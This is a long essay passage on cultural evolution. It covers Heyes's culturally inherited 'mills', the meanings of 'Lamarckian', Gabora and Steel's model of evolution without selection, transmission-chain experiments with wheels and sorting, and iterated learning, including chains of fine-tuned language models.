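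Literacy is the clearest case. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and for most of that time very few people could read, so natural selection has had little chance to produce genes for reading. Yet practised readers can hardly look at a word without reading it. Teaching has given them a new mental process, which lets them learn from people they will never meet. So at least one mill is culturally inherited, though reading might be unusual in this respect.

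Imitation is more disputed. To copy a smile, a baby has to connect the sight of another person's face with movements of its own face, which it can't see. Many psychologists have supposed that people are born with a mechanism for this. Heyes thinks babies can learn the connection by ordinary association, for instance because adults tend to smile back at them. In training experiments that fit this account, adults who practise closing a hand whenever they see one open lose much of their usual tendency to copy the movement. This shows that experience can change imitation, but not that experience built it. Some psychologists have also reported evidence against Heyes's account, that newborns, who have had little time to learn, copy adults who stick out their tongues. Attempts to repeat those results have had mixed success.

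A more general objection is that genes and culture could have built these processes together. Genes for digesting milk spread after people took up dairy farming, and genes for better imitation might have spread in the same way once there was more worth imitating. Heyes's view also seems circular, because if culture needs imitation to accumulate, it's hard to see how culture could have produced imitation.

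Birch and Heyes (2020), in *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, reply with a sequence of steps that avoids the circle. Early humans, like many animals, could learn some things by watching others without copying their exact movements. Children who learned better foraging from their mothers went on to have more children, so useful skills spread slowly. Habits of attention, such as whom to watch for what, spread in the same way. Then came explicit rules, such as "learn flint knapping from the person who makes the most symmetric shapes". Once learners could seek out experts beyond their own families, improvements could spread within a generation, and processes such as imitation and understanding other minds could evolve culturally.

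Genes still have a large role in this account. They provided bigger brains, longer childhoods, and better memory and self-control, but not special mechanisms for cultural learning. Birch and Heyes think present-day evidence from developmental psychology and neuroscience favours the view that those mechanisms are inherited culturally. Some of the earlier steps have modern parallels. For example, three- and four-year-olds are more likely to learn from an adult if they've seen other adults paying attention to that person.

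This answers the charge of circularity, since each step needs only what came before it. It doesn't show that events happened this way, and Birch and Heyes present it as a hypothesis worth investigating. Their account only partly supports Gabora. Many of the mills they discuss are ways of learning from other people, and being a good imitator doesn't make someone a source of new ideas. They also describe cultural evolution as Darwinian, which Gabora rejects. But Gabora can still draw on Heyes for the idea that people may inherit ways of thinking from each other, and literacy is strong evidence for it.

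### What each reading would require of AI models

For AI models, the first reading requires a code that the teacher and student share and that affects what the student can acquire. Ordinary text is one such code, and almost any language model can read it. When a developer trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next piece of a word, it helps a great deal if both models divide words into the same pieces. Shared starting weights are a less obvious candidate. To test any of these, a developer could give the same teacher outputs to two students, only one of which shares the code with the teacher, and see whether only that student acquires the trait. A positive result would show that the code matters, but the student might still have acquired only a set of answers.

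On the second reading, the student must learn the teacher's method of solving problems. As with the cook's apprentice, the test is whether the student approaches new problems more like its own teacher than like other equally good models, and makes the teacher's characteristic mistakes. The step-by-step reasoning that some models write out before answering is an obvious place to look for such a method. The student may also need the shared code to learn the method at all, just as someone who can't read numerals can't learn multiplication from a page of worked examples.

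## What makes inheritance Lamarckian, and whether culture also needs selection

The usual reason for calling culture Lamarckian, and the one Gabora gives, is that people pass on things they have learned during their lives, as a shopkeeper does when teaching long multiplication. Changes to the body aren't inherited this way. If you dock a dog's tail, its puppies will still have tails. The word matters in Gabora's theory, which holds that natural selection can't explain how a population evolves if its members pass on acquired changes. But writers mean at least four different things by "Lamarckian", and culture fits some of them much better than others.

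### Four meanings of "Lamarckian"

In the broadest sense, inheritance is Lamarckian if acquired changes pass to offspring. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held this view in 1809, though the idea was older. In the standard example, a giraffe stretches its neck to reach high leaves, and its young grow slightly longer necks as a result.

Other writers use "Lamarckian" to mean that variation is directed at a need. The giraffe's neck gets longer because a longer neck would be useful to it. Mutations, by contrast, arise whether or not they would help. Buskes (2016), in *Light Will Be Thrown*, explains that directed variation would make a wasteful process of selection unnecessary, since new variants would already suit their task. The economists Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) argue in *Dismantling Lamarckism* that Lamarck emphasised neither will nor effort, and that the common association of this sense with them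 comes from a hostile critic, Georges Cuvier.

A change can be acquired without being directed, and vice versa. A cook who accidentally drops mustard in the soup, likes it and teaches the new version to an apprentice has passed on an acquired change that nobody aimed at. A plant breeder who edits a gene in a seed so that the plant will resist mildew has made a directed change, but no plant acquired it by living through mildew.

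The philosopher David Hull set a stricter condition. The environment has to change an organism's phenotype (its body and behaviour), that change has to alter its genotype (its hereditary instructions), and its offspring have to inherit the altered genotype. Hodgson and Knudsen explain why the change has to pass through the genotype. If giraffes passed on their long necks directly, a newborn's neck would be as long as its mother's and wouldn't have fitted in the womb. The newborn has to inherit a stronger tendency to grow a long neck instead.

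Hull's condition also separates inheritance from infection. *Social Evolution is Lamarckian*, an essay critical of the claim in its title, uses fleas as an example. An animal can pick up fleas or a cold and pass them to another animal, but no biologist would call either case Lamarckian inheritance.

Finally, social scientists often use "Lamarckian" loosely. Hodgson and Knudsen list many authors who have described social or cultural evolution as Lamarckian, including Boyd and Richerson. In this use, it's enough that people acquire ideas, modify them and pass on the modified versions, to their children or to anyone else. Buskes thinks this makes the claim rather trivial. It's hard to deny, but it does have consequences. For example, a cook can adopt another cook's improvement the day after it's made.

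### Starting from 0.2 or from 0.9

Evolutionary algorithms give a concrete example of the difference between inheriting a change and inheriting the ability to make it. These programs search for a good solution by scoring a population of candidates, making new candidates from the best ones with some random changes, and repeating. The candidates can be neural networks that also learn during their "lifetimes".

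Suppose that a network starts with a weight of 0.2, and training moves the weight to 0.9, where the network performs well. The programmer has to decide what its child gets. Ignoring mutation, a Lamarckian child starts at 0.9. A Baldwinian child starts at 0.2 and has to learn its way to 0.9 again. (The name comes from James Mark Baldwin, one of three people who described the effect in 1896.)

The parent's learning still matters in the Baldwinian case, because it raises the parent's score and so its chance of having children. The computer scientist Peter Turney writes in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* that children inherit the ability to learn, not what their parents learned. But learning has drawbacks, so a network that happens to start at 0.4 has an advantage over one that starts at 0.2. Over many generations, selection may move the starting weight to 0.9. Someone who saw only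 the first and last generations might well conclude that the networks had inherited what their ancestors learned, even though no learned weight was ever copied.

Lamarckian inheritance is quicker while the task stays the same. If the task changes so that the best weight is 0.3, the Baldwinian child is better placed. Hodgson and Knudsen similarly worry that in a changing environment, Lamarckian inheritance could lock a species into an inferior adaptation too soon.

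Copying the 0.9 is easy because it's the same kind of thing as the 0.2, but Turney points out that this isn't always the case. In one of his projects, the genotype was a string of bits that influenced how a program learned, and the phenotype was the decision tree (a flowchart for classifying cases) that the program learned from its data. The program could easily produce a tree from the bits and the data, but no known algorithm could recover the bits from the tree. Lamarckian inheritance in Hull's sense requires this backward step, which Turney expects to be intractable for most interesting problems.

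Developers who fine-tune a copy of a trained model avoid that difficulty, because the weights from one round of training can be the starting weights for the next. A distilled student differs from both kinds of child. It doesn't start from the teacher's 0.9, but it can learn from the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't have to rediscover everything from the original data. Distillation is Lamarckian in the broad sense, because the teacher acquired its abilities in training, but Hull's condition is harder to apply.

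### What counts as the genotype in culture

To apply Hull's condition to culture, you need to know which part of culture is the genotype, and people have given incompatible answers.

Hull thought ideas were the analogue of genes. If so, when Ann's argument spreads to Bill, something gene-like has moved from one host to another. No characteristic has turned into a gene, so the process is more like infection than Lamarckian inheritance.

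Turney assigns the roles the other way round, treating sentences, songs and films as the genotypes and the ideas they produce in people's heads as the phenotypes. An explanation you hear develops into an idea over a few seconds or days, and you may later explain that idea to someone else in your own words. If those words encode the idea as it has developed in your head, you have turned a phenotype back into a genotype, and the process is Lamarckian.

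That is how it feels from the inside, but Turney doesn't trust introspection. Suppose one kind of bird flies to an island, and ten thousand years later a different kind flies away. Nobody would infer that the birds had inherited acquired characteristics, because ordinary evolution on the island could explain the difference. Sentences might mutate and recombine in a brain in the same way, only much faster, so that what you say is a descendant of what you heard or read. This seems a bit far-fetched when someone is explaining how to change a tyre. But Turney makes a good point that the two accounts predict nearly the same speech, so you'd have to look inside the brain to tell them apart.

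Hodgson and Knudsen report that, for Susan Blackmore, whether cultural inheritance is Lamarckian depends on what people copy. If a friend puts too much salt in the soup one evening and you work out how to make it by tasting it, yours will be too salty as well. It won't be if you copy the recipe instead. Only copying the product, rather than the instructions, can pass on changes that the product acquired while someone was making it.

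Hodgson and Knudsen suggest that a social genotype is a set of dispositions to behave in particular ways in given situations, such as a person's habits or a firm's routines. On this view, the older cook's habit with late fish is part of a genotype and the plate of fish part of a phenotype. They conclude that the Lamarckian label doesn't readily transfer to society, although they accept that a firm can change its own routines.

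Their scheme is probably the most useful for AI models, since trained weights determine how a model is disposed to behave, and its outputs are the behaviour. Copying the weights therefore passes on the genotype, including any changes made by training. In distillation, the student learns only from the phenotype. Whether distillation meets Hull's condition depends on whether the student acquires the teacher's dispositions or only a good imitation of the behaviour it was trained on, which can't be settled by definition.

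Gabora can't rely on Hull's condition, because in Gabora's theory culture has no self-assembly code into which acquired changes could be written. In *An Evolutionary Process Without Variation and Selection*, Gabora and Steel (2021) accept that their account of culture is Lamarckian only by the less restrictive standards. The "Lamarckian process" of the 2008 paper is therefore Lamarckian in the broad sense that people pass on what they acquire.

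### Whether acquired change swamps selection

Gabora uses this modest claim to support a much bolder one, that selection is a good explanation only where acquired change is negligible. Darwin had to explain how species accumulate adaptations even though each generation starts without what its parents acquired. His answer was selection among inherited differences, which is slow because organisms have to grow up and breed before it has any effect. An animal can learn a great deal in a day, and Gabora argues that if its offspring kept all of that, the acquired changes would overwhelm the effects of selection.

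The transmission of acquired traits isn't negligible in culture. Once someone had thought of putting a handle on a cup, other people could make cups with handles without waiting for the makers of plain cups to die out. Gabora concludes that culture evolves by communal exchange, in which individuals share innovations and all of them are transformed. Products can still compete in shops, but an outdated style of music may go on affecting how people think long after it has stopped selling, so losing that competition doesn't remove it from the worldviews that are evolving.

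The weak point in this argument is the premise that selection is slow. Selection is slow in giraffes because it works through births and deaths, but a home cook can try three recipes in a week and keep one. By Gabora and Steel's own definition, a cultural generation can be as short as the time between taking in an idea and expressing it, and one idea can go through several generations in a discussion. Selection among ideas could then be about as fast as the changes that are supposed to overwhelm it.

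Cultural change still needs selection even when it is deliberate. Buskes argues that it looks smoothly guided only in retrospect, once people have left the failures out of the story. Potters presumably made many handles that snapped off or were too hot to hold before they settled on good ones.

Hodgson and Knudsen go further and argue that Lamarckian inheritance itself depends on selection. Organisms acquire stiff joints and bad eyesight as well as strong muscles, and a species that passed on everything would accumulate damage. In biology, only selection could explain why improvements would be inherited and injuries would not. People acquire bad habits about as easily as good ones, so culture needs a filter too. Gabora would reply that people use judgement about what to change and what to pass on. They do, and this is an important difference from mutation, but that judgement is itself a filter.

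In a 2013 commentary on Gabora's theory, the archaeologists Mark Madsen and Carl Lipo raised a related objection. They defined natural selection broadly, as requiring only variation, inheritance and differential success. By that definition, they said, EVOC has all the features of selection. Its agents copy a neighbour's action only if it scores better than their own, so better actions replace worse ones.

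In *Reply to Commentaries on An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change*, Gabora (2013) answered that EVOC doesn't qualify because its agents acquire their actions instead of inheriting them and don't invent at random. Gabora agreed that people select one brand of peanut butter over another, but distinguished this from the selection of instructions for building self-replicating things.

The reply works under Gabora's definitions. Gabora and Steel define selection as the differential replication of "randomly generated heritable variation", which excludes peanut butter and EVOC. This definition also excludes a lot of biology. When Madsen and Lipo pointed out that natural selection operates in many organisms that don't shield their hereditary information as animals do, Gabora replied that those organisms evolve by communal exchange and not by natural selection. Few biologists would say this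 about bacteria. When an antibiotic kills the susceptible ones and the resistant ones multiply, that is a textbook case of natural selection, even if some of them got the resistance gene from a neighbour.

It's more informative to ask what makes the actions in EVOC improve. If the program never compared scores, agents would copy any neighbour, keep every invention and learn no rules of thumb. They would still share constantly and pass on acquired changes, but there would be no reason to expect their actions to get better. So communal exchange can't explain improvement without some standard of success, whether or not we call the use of that standard "selection".

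### Self-Other Reorganisation

Gabora and the mathematician Mike Steel have tried to show that a group can evolve without selection, and even without lasting variation. They call the process Self-Other Reorganisation because networks both reorganise themselves and change one another.

The networks are a precise version of the self-sustaining sets that Kauffman proposed for the origin of life. A network has a "food set" of items that are available at the start, and reactions that turn items into other items. A set of reactions counts as self-sustaining if it meets two conditions:

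- Each reaction has a catalyst that is either in the food set or produced by the set itself.
- Every ingredient can be made from the food set using only reactions in the set.

In a mind, the items are ideas and memories, a reaction is a mental operation such as combining two concepts, and the catalyst is whatever prompts that operation. For example, a guest's request for something without meat might prompt a cook who knows about custard and leeks to think of leek custard.

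The food set of a mind includes whatever a person learned from others or from direct experience, but not what the person thought up. If Alice thinks of an idea, it's an acquired trait of hers. If she tells Bob, it becomes part of Bob's food set, because he didn't generate it. If Bob then uses it to come up with his own idea, that new idea is an acquired trait of his.

Gabora and Steel can use this to trace an innovation back to the person who came up with it. But Bob gets only Alice's idea, not the network that generated it. Bob's mind does change when he takes in the idea, but only products pass between individuals in their model, so we can't tell from the model whether he also inherits some of Alice's way of thinking.

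In their main scenario, everyone in a group is identical. One individual encounters something new and responds by producing *p*, which is beneficial. The others come across *p* and benefit as well. One of them turns it into *p′*, which is better still, and so on. Nobody is born, dies or competes with anyone else.

In the mathematical model, each individual invents at rate λ, and products spread through the group at rate ρ. An invention either starts a new line of products or modifies the latest version in an existing line, and all these options are equally likely. With three lines available, for instance, there is a one in four chance of starting a fourth. The complexity of a product is the number of inventive steps in its history, so an original has a complexity of 1 and each modification adds 1.

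If ρ is very large compared with λ, every product reaches everyone before the next one appears. A group of *N* people then acts like a single inventor who works *N* times as fast. If nothing spreads, they act like *N* separate inventors. The expected number of inventions is the same in both cases, but far more of them build on earlier ones when products spread.

By a rough calculation, the complexity of the most complex products grows at least as fast as √*N*, where *N* is the size of the group. When there are *k* lines, the next invention has a 1/(*k* + 1) chance of starting a new one, so new lines become rarer. It takes about 1 + 2 + … + *k*, or roughly *k*²/2, inventions to get *k* lines. After *n* inventions there are therefore about √(2*n*) lines, with an average of √(*n*/2) steps in each. The most complex product must be at least as complex as this average, which grows as √*N* because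 *n* is proportional to *N*.

Without sharing, no product can have more steps than its inventor took. A larger group is more likely to include someone unusually prolific, but the number of inventions by its most prolific member grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the group's size, *N*.

Suppose the group grows from 100 people to 10,000. The square root of its size goes from 10 to 100, while the logarithm only doubles. By the time each person has made one invention on average, the 100 people who share will have about 14 lines of products averaging 7 steps each, and the 10,000 will have about 141 lines averaging 71 steps. Among people who don't share, the most prolific of the 100 will typically have made about four inventions, and the most prolific of the 10,000 about seven.

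That striking difference is a good reason to think that large, well-connected groups can build things that isolated people can't. But it isn't evidence that selection is unnecessary, because both sides of the comparison lack selection. Complexity here is also just a count of modifications, so a soup recipe that 71 people had altered in turn would count as complex even if it were inedible. In the scenario with *p* and *p′*, each version is better than the last only because Gabora and Steel stipulate it.

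### The charge of tautology

Zachar, Máté and Számadó (2024) mainly criticize this stipulation in *Tautology explains evolution without variation and selection*. They argue that Gabora and Steel define evolution as cumulative adaptive change, allow only beneficial changes into the model, and then conclude that it evolves without selection. But most random changes are neutral or harmful, and without selection the harmful ones would spread as easily as the beneficial ones.

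They also consider the mathematics unoriginal. The standard epidemic model divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered, and they see Self-Other Reorganisation as practically its simplest case, in which nobody recovers. New products correspond to new infections, and if each spreads fast enough, everyone ends up with the same ones. When Zachar and colleagues added degradation and imperfect copying to their own version of the model, beneficial changes no longer accumulated.

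Gabora and Steel reply that their model is not a tautology because it makes a falsifiable prediction that complexity increases with the rate of sharing. They add, correctly, that their critics' simulation reproduced this result. But the critics' complaint was about benefit, and a model can make a falsifiable prediction about complexity while still assuming the benefit.

They also object that the critics' simulation contains no self-sustaining networks, which become harder to disrupt as they grow. For example, a network that at first depends on an outside stimulus may later produce its own catalyst and no longer need the stimulus. This objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the square-root result, which you can derive (as above) without mentioning networks.

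Their more substantial answer is that the theory does allow for harmful changes, but these are less likely than beneficial ones to become a stable part of a network. They give the example of Clive, a psychotherapy client whose wife has called him a moron and who has started to interpret other events as proof that he is stupid. The therapist praises his problem-solving and laughs at one of his jokes. Clive comes to believe that he is funny, and the old belief loses much of its influence. The therapist doesn't have Clive act out every possible response and then pick the best.

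That does seem to be adaptive change without competing variants, but it doesn't support the claim that networks favour what is good for them. Before the therapy, "I am stupid" was part of a stable, self-sustaining network, and Clive kept finding evidence that fitted it. Gabora and Steel cite confirmation bias, people's tendency to accept what agrees with their existing beliefs, as a reason to find their theory psychologically plausible, but this bias protects bad beliefs as well as good ones. Clive improved because the therapist had some idea of what would help him and steered him towards it.

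### Large language models as a test case

Gabora and Steel give large language models such as ChatGPT as another example of adaptive change without selection. They say that such models get better at understanding and producing language through statistical learning, not through anything equivalent to natural selection.

For a single training run this is basically right. There is only one network, with no rivals to outcompete, and the changes to its weights are directed, unlike mutations. Zachar and colleagues don't think cumulative adaptive change could happen in nature without variation and selection. Training isn't a natural process, but it shows that improvement can happen without selection among rivals.

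It doesn't show that improvement is possible without a standard of success. Developers choose a loss function, a formula that measures how far the model's output is from the output they want, and every adjustment aims to reduce that distance. The loss function plays roughly the role for the model that the therapist played for Clive. If you replaced it with one that rewarded wrong predictions, the same procedure would make the model steadily worse at language.

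The example also conflicts with what Gabora and Steel wrote in 2021. They counted a change as adaptive only if it contributes to the entity's own efficiency, survival or replication, and said that the results of optimisation algorithms are adaptive only insofar as they benefit us. Training a language model is optimisation. Gabora's 2013 standard for culture was looser and required only a criterion by which some outputs rate higher than others. Language models easily meet that standard, but so do the actions in EVOC and the peanut butter. Gabora and Steel also don't explain in what sense a language model is a self-sustaining network, or which other individuals it exchanges anything with, so it's hard to see it as a case of Self-Other Reorganisation in particular.

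Selection does operate across training runs. Developers try different data and settings, test the resulting models, and drop most of them. They release the models that do well, and other developers use some of these as base models for thousands more, which inherit their weights. This process has variation, inheritance and differential success, the only conditions Madsen and Lipo set, and the inherited changes are ones the base models acquired in training. Neither training nor selection has made the other unimportant, since training produces the improvements within each model and developers' choices determine which models have descendants.

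## Experiments on whether learners pass on products, procedures or understanding

Gabora and Steel's model leaves open whether an inventor's way of thinking spreads along with the invention. Psychologists have looked for evidence in small artificial cultures. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) describes the transmission chain among other designs. In a transmission chain, one person works on a task, the next person sees some of the result and then tries the task, and so on. Each person counts as a generation. The researchers decide exactly what each learner sees and can assign people at random, so that learners with different teachers start out alike on average.

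### Planes that show their folds

Caldwell and Millen had already found that paper planes and towers of spaghetti and clay improve when people take turns building them. They used what *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes as a replacement method, in which researchers repeatedly remove one member of a small group and bring in a newcomer. Each person made only one attempt and had the same amount of time, so the improvement had to come from what people picked up from each other.

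Their next study, *Social Learning Mechanisms and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2009), tested what the newcomers needed to see. It put 700 people into 70 of these groups. Some newcomers could watch others fold planes, some could be taught, and some could only look at finished planes. The planes flew further over the generations in every case, so seeing finished planes was enough for the designs to improve.

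But a paper plane is an unusual product, because you can see from its folds how it was made. Wasielewski (2014), in *Imitation Is Necessary for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in an Unfamiliar, Opaque Task*, had groups build weight-bearing devices from reed and clay, and it's harder to tell from these how they were made. In that task, people did need to see the actions involved. How much people can learn from a product seems to depend on how easily they can tell how it was made.

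### A wheel that got faster

It's hard to judge understanding from paper planes, because people can copy a fold without knowing what it does. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi measured understanding separately in an experiment published in 2019. They timed a wheel as it rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had a weight on each of its four spokes, and participants could set each weight to any of 12 positions. Two things affect the wheel's speed. It spins up more easily if the weights are close to the axle, because this lowers its moment of inertia, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass is above and ahead of the axle.

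Fourteen chains of five French students tried to make the wheel faster. Each student had five tries and saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

The average speed on a student's last try rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, so the wheel covered the metre in about 25 seconds instead of 29. The fastest possible speed was about 154. But the average score on the test went from 4.6 out of 10 to 4.5, when students who guessed would average 3.3. A student can notice that a wheel is faster than the last one, and start from there, without knowing why it is faster.

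In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory of the wheel for the next person. This didn't make the wheels improve any faster, and overall understanding barely changed. Most of the theories were wrong or covered only one of the two factors. Students who inherited a theory about inertia did better than others on the questions about inertia but worse on those about the centre of mass. A theory about the centre of mass had the opposite effect, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled in the overall scores.

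François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon doubted that understanding had stayed flat. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak recounts that they noticed the test offered three answers for each pair, "wheel 1", "wheel 2" and "no difference", and the third was always wrong. A student who assumed that all three were correct about equally often would lose a lot of points. So the Lyon group built its own wheel, wrote two longer tests without the "no difference" option, and found that understanding rose along with speed.

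The criticism of the test doesn't seem decisive by itself, because the bad option would lower scores in every generation, and students who had come to understand the wheel should have stopped choosing it. The new data are a better reason for doubt, and a third group has since added to them. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran 18 chains of five people in Gothenburg, also without the "no difference" option. Test scores rose only slightly and did not correlate with wheel speed. But the researchers also graded people's written theories from 0 to 4, and these grades rose by about 0.4 per generation over the first four generations. Better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test measures the wrong thing, because people practise building wheels but are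 tested on comparing pictures of them.

That's a fair point about the test, although the theories aren't a clean measure either. Everyone after the first generation had read the previous person's theory, so a good one could be partly a good copy. (In the last generation, whose members knew that nobody would read what they wrote, the quality dropped.)

Even if the Lyon group is right that understanding rises, it might not be inherited. Högberg and colleagues report that in Lyon, people who worked with the wheel without seeing anyone else's results also came to understand it better. They learned from the wheel itself, as the dry stone wallers learn from gravity and limestone. In a later experiment, reported in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, the Lyon group gave people only partial or degraded information about earlier attempts.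 Performance and understanding still rose, and people's solutions became more alike. The group describes technical reasoning as a way of reconstructing what the information leaves out. If so, later participants may understand the wheel better partly because they start from better wheels, and not because they received anyone's understanding.

### Inheriting a theory, right or wrong

A test of whether part of an internal model can pass from one person to another works better if the learner is given a model they would be unlikely to arrive at alone. *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) did this with the same kind of wheel and 200 people. A control group of 40 got no theory. Four other groups of 40 each got a theory written by an earlier participant: a correct one, one about inertia only, one about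 the centre of mass only, or a misleading one, that the horizontal weights should be closer to the axle than the vertical ones. The theory disappeared from the screen before the first run. After five tries with accurate feedback, everyone wrote down their own theory.

| Theory | Share who ended with it after receiving no theory | Share who ended with it after receiving it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 45% |
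| Inertia only | 43% | 63% |
| Centre of mass only | 18% | 45% |
| Misleading | 0% | 30% |

The first and last rows are the most informative, because nobody in the control group ended up with either theory. Attraction can't easily explain why 30% of one group held a false belief that nobody in the control group formed from the wheel alone. The theory also affected what people did, as 40% of the group with the misleading theory chose a final wheel that fitted it, compared with 13% of the controls.

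A false theory survived five tries even though people could see how fast each wheel went. All the groups tried nearly five different wheels in their five tries, but what they tried depended on the theory they had received. Someone who believes that the vertical weights should be further out will mostly test how far out to put them. They will find that some distances work better than others and improve their wheel, but they will never build the one that would show them what they're missing.

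These people inherited part of a model, and it shaped what they produced. But they got it from a written statement, which is about as direct as communication between two people can be. The final wheels of those with the misleading theory were also about as fast, on average, as those of the controls, so you couldn't have told from speed who had inherited that theory.

### Sorting six pictures

A learner who only sees what a teacher does has to infer the rule behind it. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues studied this kind of learning in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), with 3,450 people in 20 populations over 12 generations. Each person had to put six pictures into a hidden order by comparing two at a time. If the two were in the wrong order, they swapped places. Fewer comparisons earned a higher score.

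Many people in the first generation, who worked alone, had no method that the researchers could identify. Among the 150 people in that generation, 26 used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort. In selection sort, you compare the first position with each of the others in turn, then the second with each of those after it, and continue this way for 15 comparisons. The sequence of comparisons never changes, and it always puts the pictures in order. In gnome sort, you take the next picture and move it back past its neighbours until it stops swapping, then return to where you left off. This can take as few as five comparisons, and averages about 11 if the pictures start in random order. But you have to remember your place, and your next step depends on whether the last pair swapped.

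After the first generation, everyone could learn from up to three people in the generation before, who provided a demonstration and a written description. Learners could see how well the possible teachers had scored in only half the populations. The populations came in pairs with the same first generation, so any later difference within a pair had to come from how people learned or from chance.

Selection sort came to dominate nine of the ten populations where scores were hidden. Where people could see the scores, gnome sort dominated eight out of ten, and more than half of the people in the last two generations used it. Average scores in the last four generations were 0.51 with visible scores and 0.43 without, compared with 0.33 for people working alone. (One might suspect that a chain does better only because it has more practice in total. In a follow-up, people who worked alone for as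 long as four generations put together did better than the groups with hidden scores, but still worse than those who could choose good teachers.)

So procedures can pass from person to person, and the two algorithms differ in how much a learner has to work out. You can learn selection sort by memorising the demonstration, since the same 15 comparisons will sort any six pictures. To learn gnome sort, you have to work out the rule behind the demonstrator's comparisons, because copying them move for move will often fail on a different set of pictures. In Heyes's terms, gnome sort is therefore more like a mill than like grist, though quite a small one.

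Learners did often manage this, and another follow-up found that demonstrations did more than written descriptions to pass on the complex algorithms. However, about 65% of the people who learned from a high scorer did not become high scorers themselves. Gnome sort still spread because enough people chose to learn from its users to make up for these failures. The populations with hidden scores shared just as much but mostly lost the better method. This is some evidence against the idea that communal exchange doesn't need selection, because here learners' choice of teachers determined which procedure survived.

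Nobody tested whether these people understood why gnome sort works. They may have known only the procedure, which was enough to sort pictures their teachers had never seen.

### Where a long chain ends up

If learners fill in part of what they learn, their own tendencies should accumulate as a chain gets longer. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out how far this accumulation goes. In iterated learning, each learner infers a hypothesis from the previous learner's outputs and then produces outputs for the next. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, the probability it assigns to each hypothesis before seeing any evidence, and updates it according to how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence.

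Suppose there are two kinds of cook. Leek cooks put leeks in three soups out of four and onions in the rest, and onion cooks do the opposite. An apprentice tastes one soup, infers which kind of cook made it, becomes that kind of cook, and makes one soup for the next apprentice. Every apprentice starts with a 75% prior that the cook is a leek cook.

If the soup has leeks in it, the apprentice compares 0.75 × 0.75 for a leek cook with 0.25 × 0.25 for an onion cook. The ratio is nine to one, so the probability of a leek cook rises to 90%. If the soup has onions, the apprentice compares 0.75 × 0.25 with 0.25 × 0.75. These are equal, so the probability of a leek cook is 50%. If apprentices choose their style at random with these probabilities, the apprentice of an onion cook becomes a leek cook with probability 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6, and the probability for the apprentice of a leek cook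 is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8.

In a chain that begins with an onion cook, the first apprentice therefore has a 60% chance of being a leek cook, the second 72% and the third 74.4%. In a chain that begins with a leek cook, the chances are 80%, 76% and 75.2%. Both sequences approach 75%, the prior. Whether the first teacher is an onion cook or a leek cook changes the first apprentice's chance by 20 percentage points, the second's by 4 and the third's by less than 1.

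Griffiths and Kalish proved that this happens for any set of hypotheses and any amount of evidence, as long as learners choose at random in this way and every hypothesis can be abandoned. More evidence only slows it down. If each apprentice tastes three soups, then in a chain that begins with an onion cook, the first apprentice has a 40% chance of being a leek cook and the fifth has a 73% chance.

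Learners who always pick the likelier hypothesis can make it more common than their prior would suggest. If the prior probability of leeks is 80% and each apprentice tastes three soups, an apprentice becomes a leek cook unless all three contain onions. In the long run, about 97% of apprentices are leek cooks, although none started with a stronger preference for leeks than the first.

There is some evidence that people behave like this. In a 2007 experiment by Kalish and others, people learned how one quantity depends on another, and each person's answers were used to teach the next. Within about four generations, the answers settled on a straight line sloping upwards, whatever relationship the first person had seen.

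The mathematics fits Sperber's view of culture rather well, with the prior as the attractor. It also shows why resemblance at the end of a long chain is poor evidence of inheritance. If the first teacher used leeks, the tenth apprentice probably does too, but would have been just as likely to use them if the first teacher hadn't. The teacher still matters a good deal to the first apprentice, though, and most human learning is less isolated than this. The outcome depends on more than the prior if learners have several teachers, as Gabora's children do, or can check what they've learned against the world, as the wheel builders could by testing their wheel.

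### Chains of language models

Developers sometimes train a language model on text that an earlier model wrote. If they do this repeatedly, the text tends to lose variety and eventually quality, which researchers call model collapse. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) treated this process as iterated learning in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. They used two small open-weight models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on them. Only text passed from one generation to the next, and the base model's weights served as every learner's prior.

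They measured how systematically the text expressed similar meanings in similar forms. For instance, sentences about giving someone a book and giving someone a prize describe the same kind of event, so in systematic text they would tend to have the same structure. On their scale, this rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The rise may have occurred just because the first round of training cleaned up messy human text, so they also started with artificial text that was already as regular as they could make it. The measure went from 0.52 to 0.54 and then down to 0.33.

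The two chains started from very different text but ended up close together on this measure, as one would expect if the receiver determines much of the outcome. The rise followed by a fall doesn't fit neatly with convergence to a prior, though, because Ren and colleagues proved in 2024 that a chain of models that learn in a roughly Bayesian way amplifies its prior biases steadily. The settings Guo and colleagues used to generate text may also have exaggerated the models' preferences. These settings made likely words likelier and excluded the least likely ones, so each generation's text was more typical than the model's own probabilities would produce, a bit like the work of the apprentices who always pick the likelier style.

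The systematic structure survived when the researchers kept the 70% of passages that a larger model scored highest for question answering, consistency and summarising, but not when they kept a random 70%. As with the sorting algorithms, what survived depended on whether the better examples were selected.

Because all the models shared a base, this experiment can't show how much a student takes from its particular teacher, and is better suited to finding out what the base model contributes. According to *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), a study of people and language models developing an artificial language together, researchers have used iterated learning to discover biases in language models too subtle to notice in a single round. Some of these biases probably come from people. In their 2024 review, Derex and colleagues note that language models summarising stories favour many of the same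 things as people in transmission chains, who tend to keep negative information over positive and prefer details that fit a stereotype.

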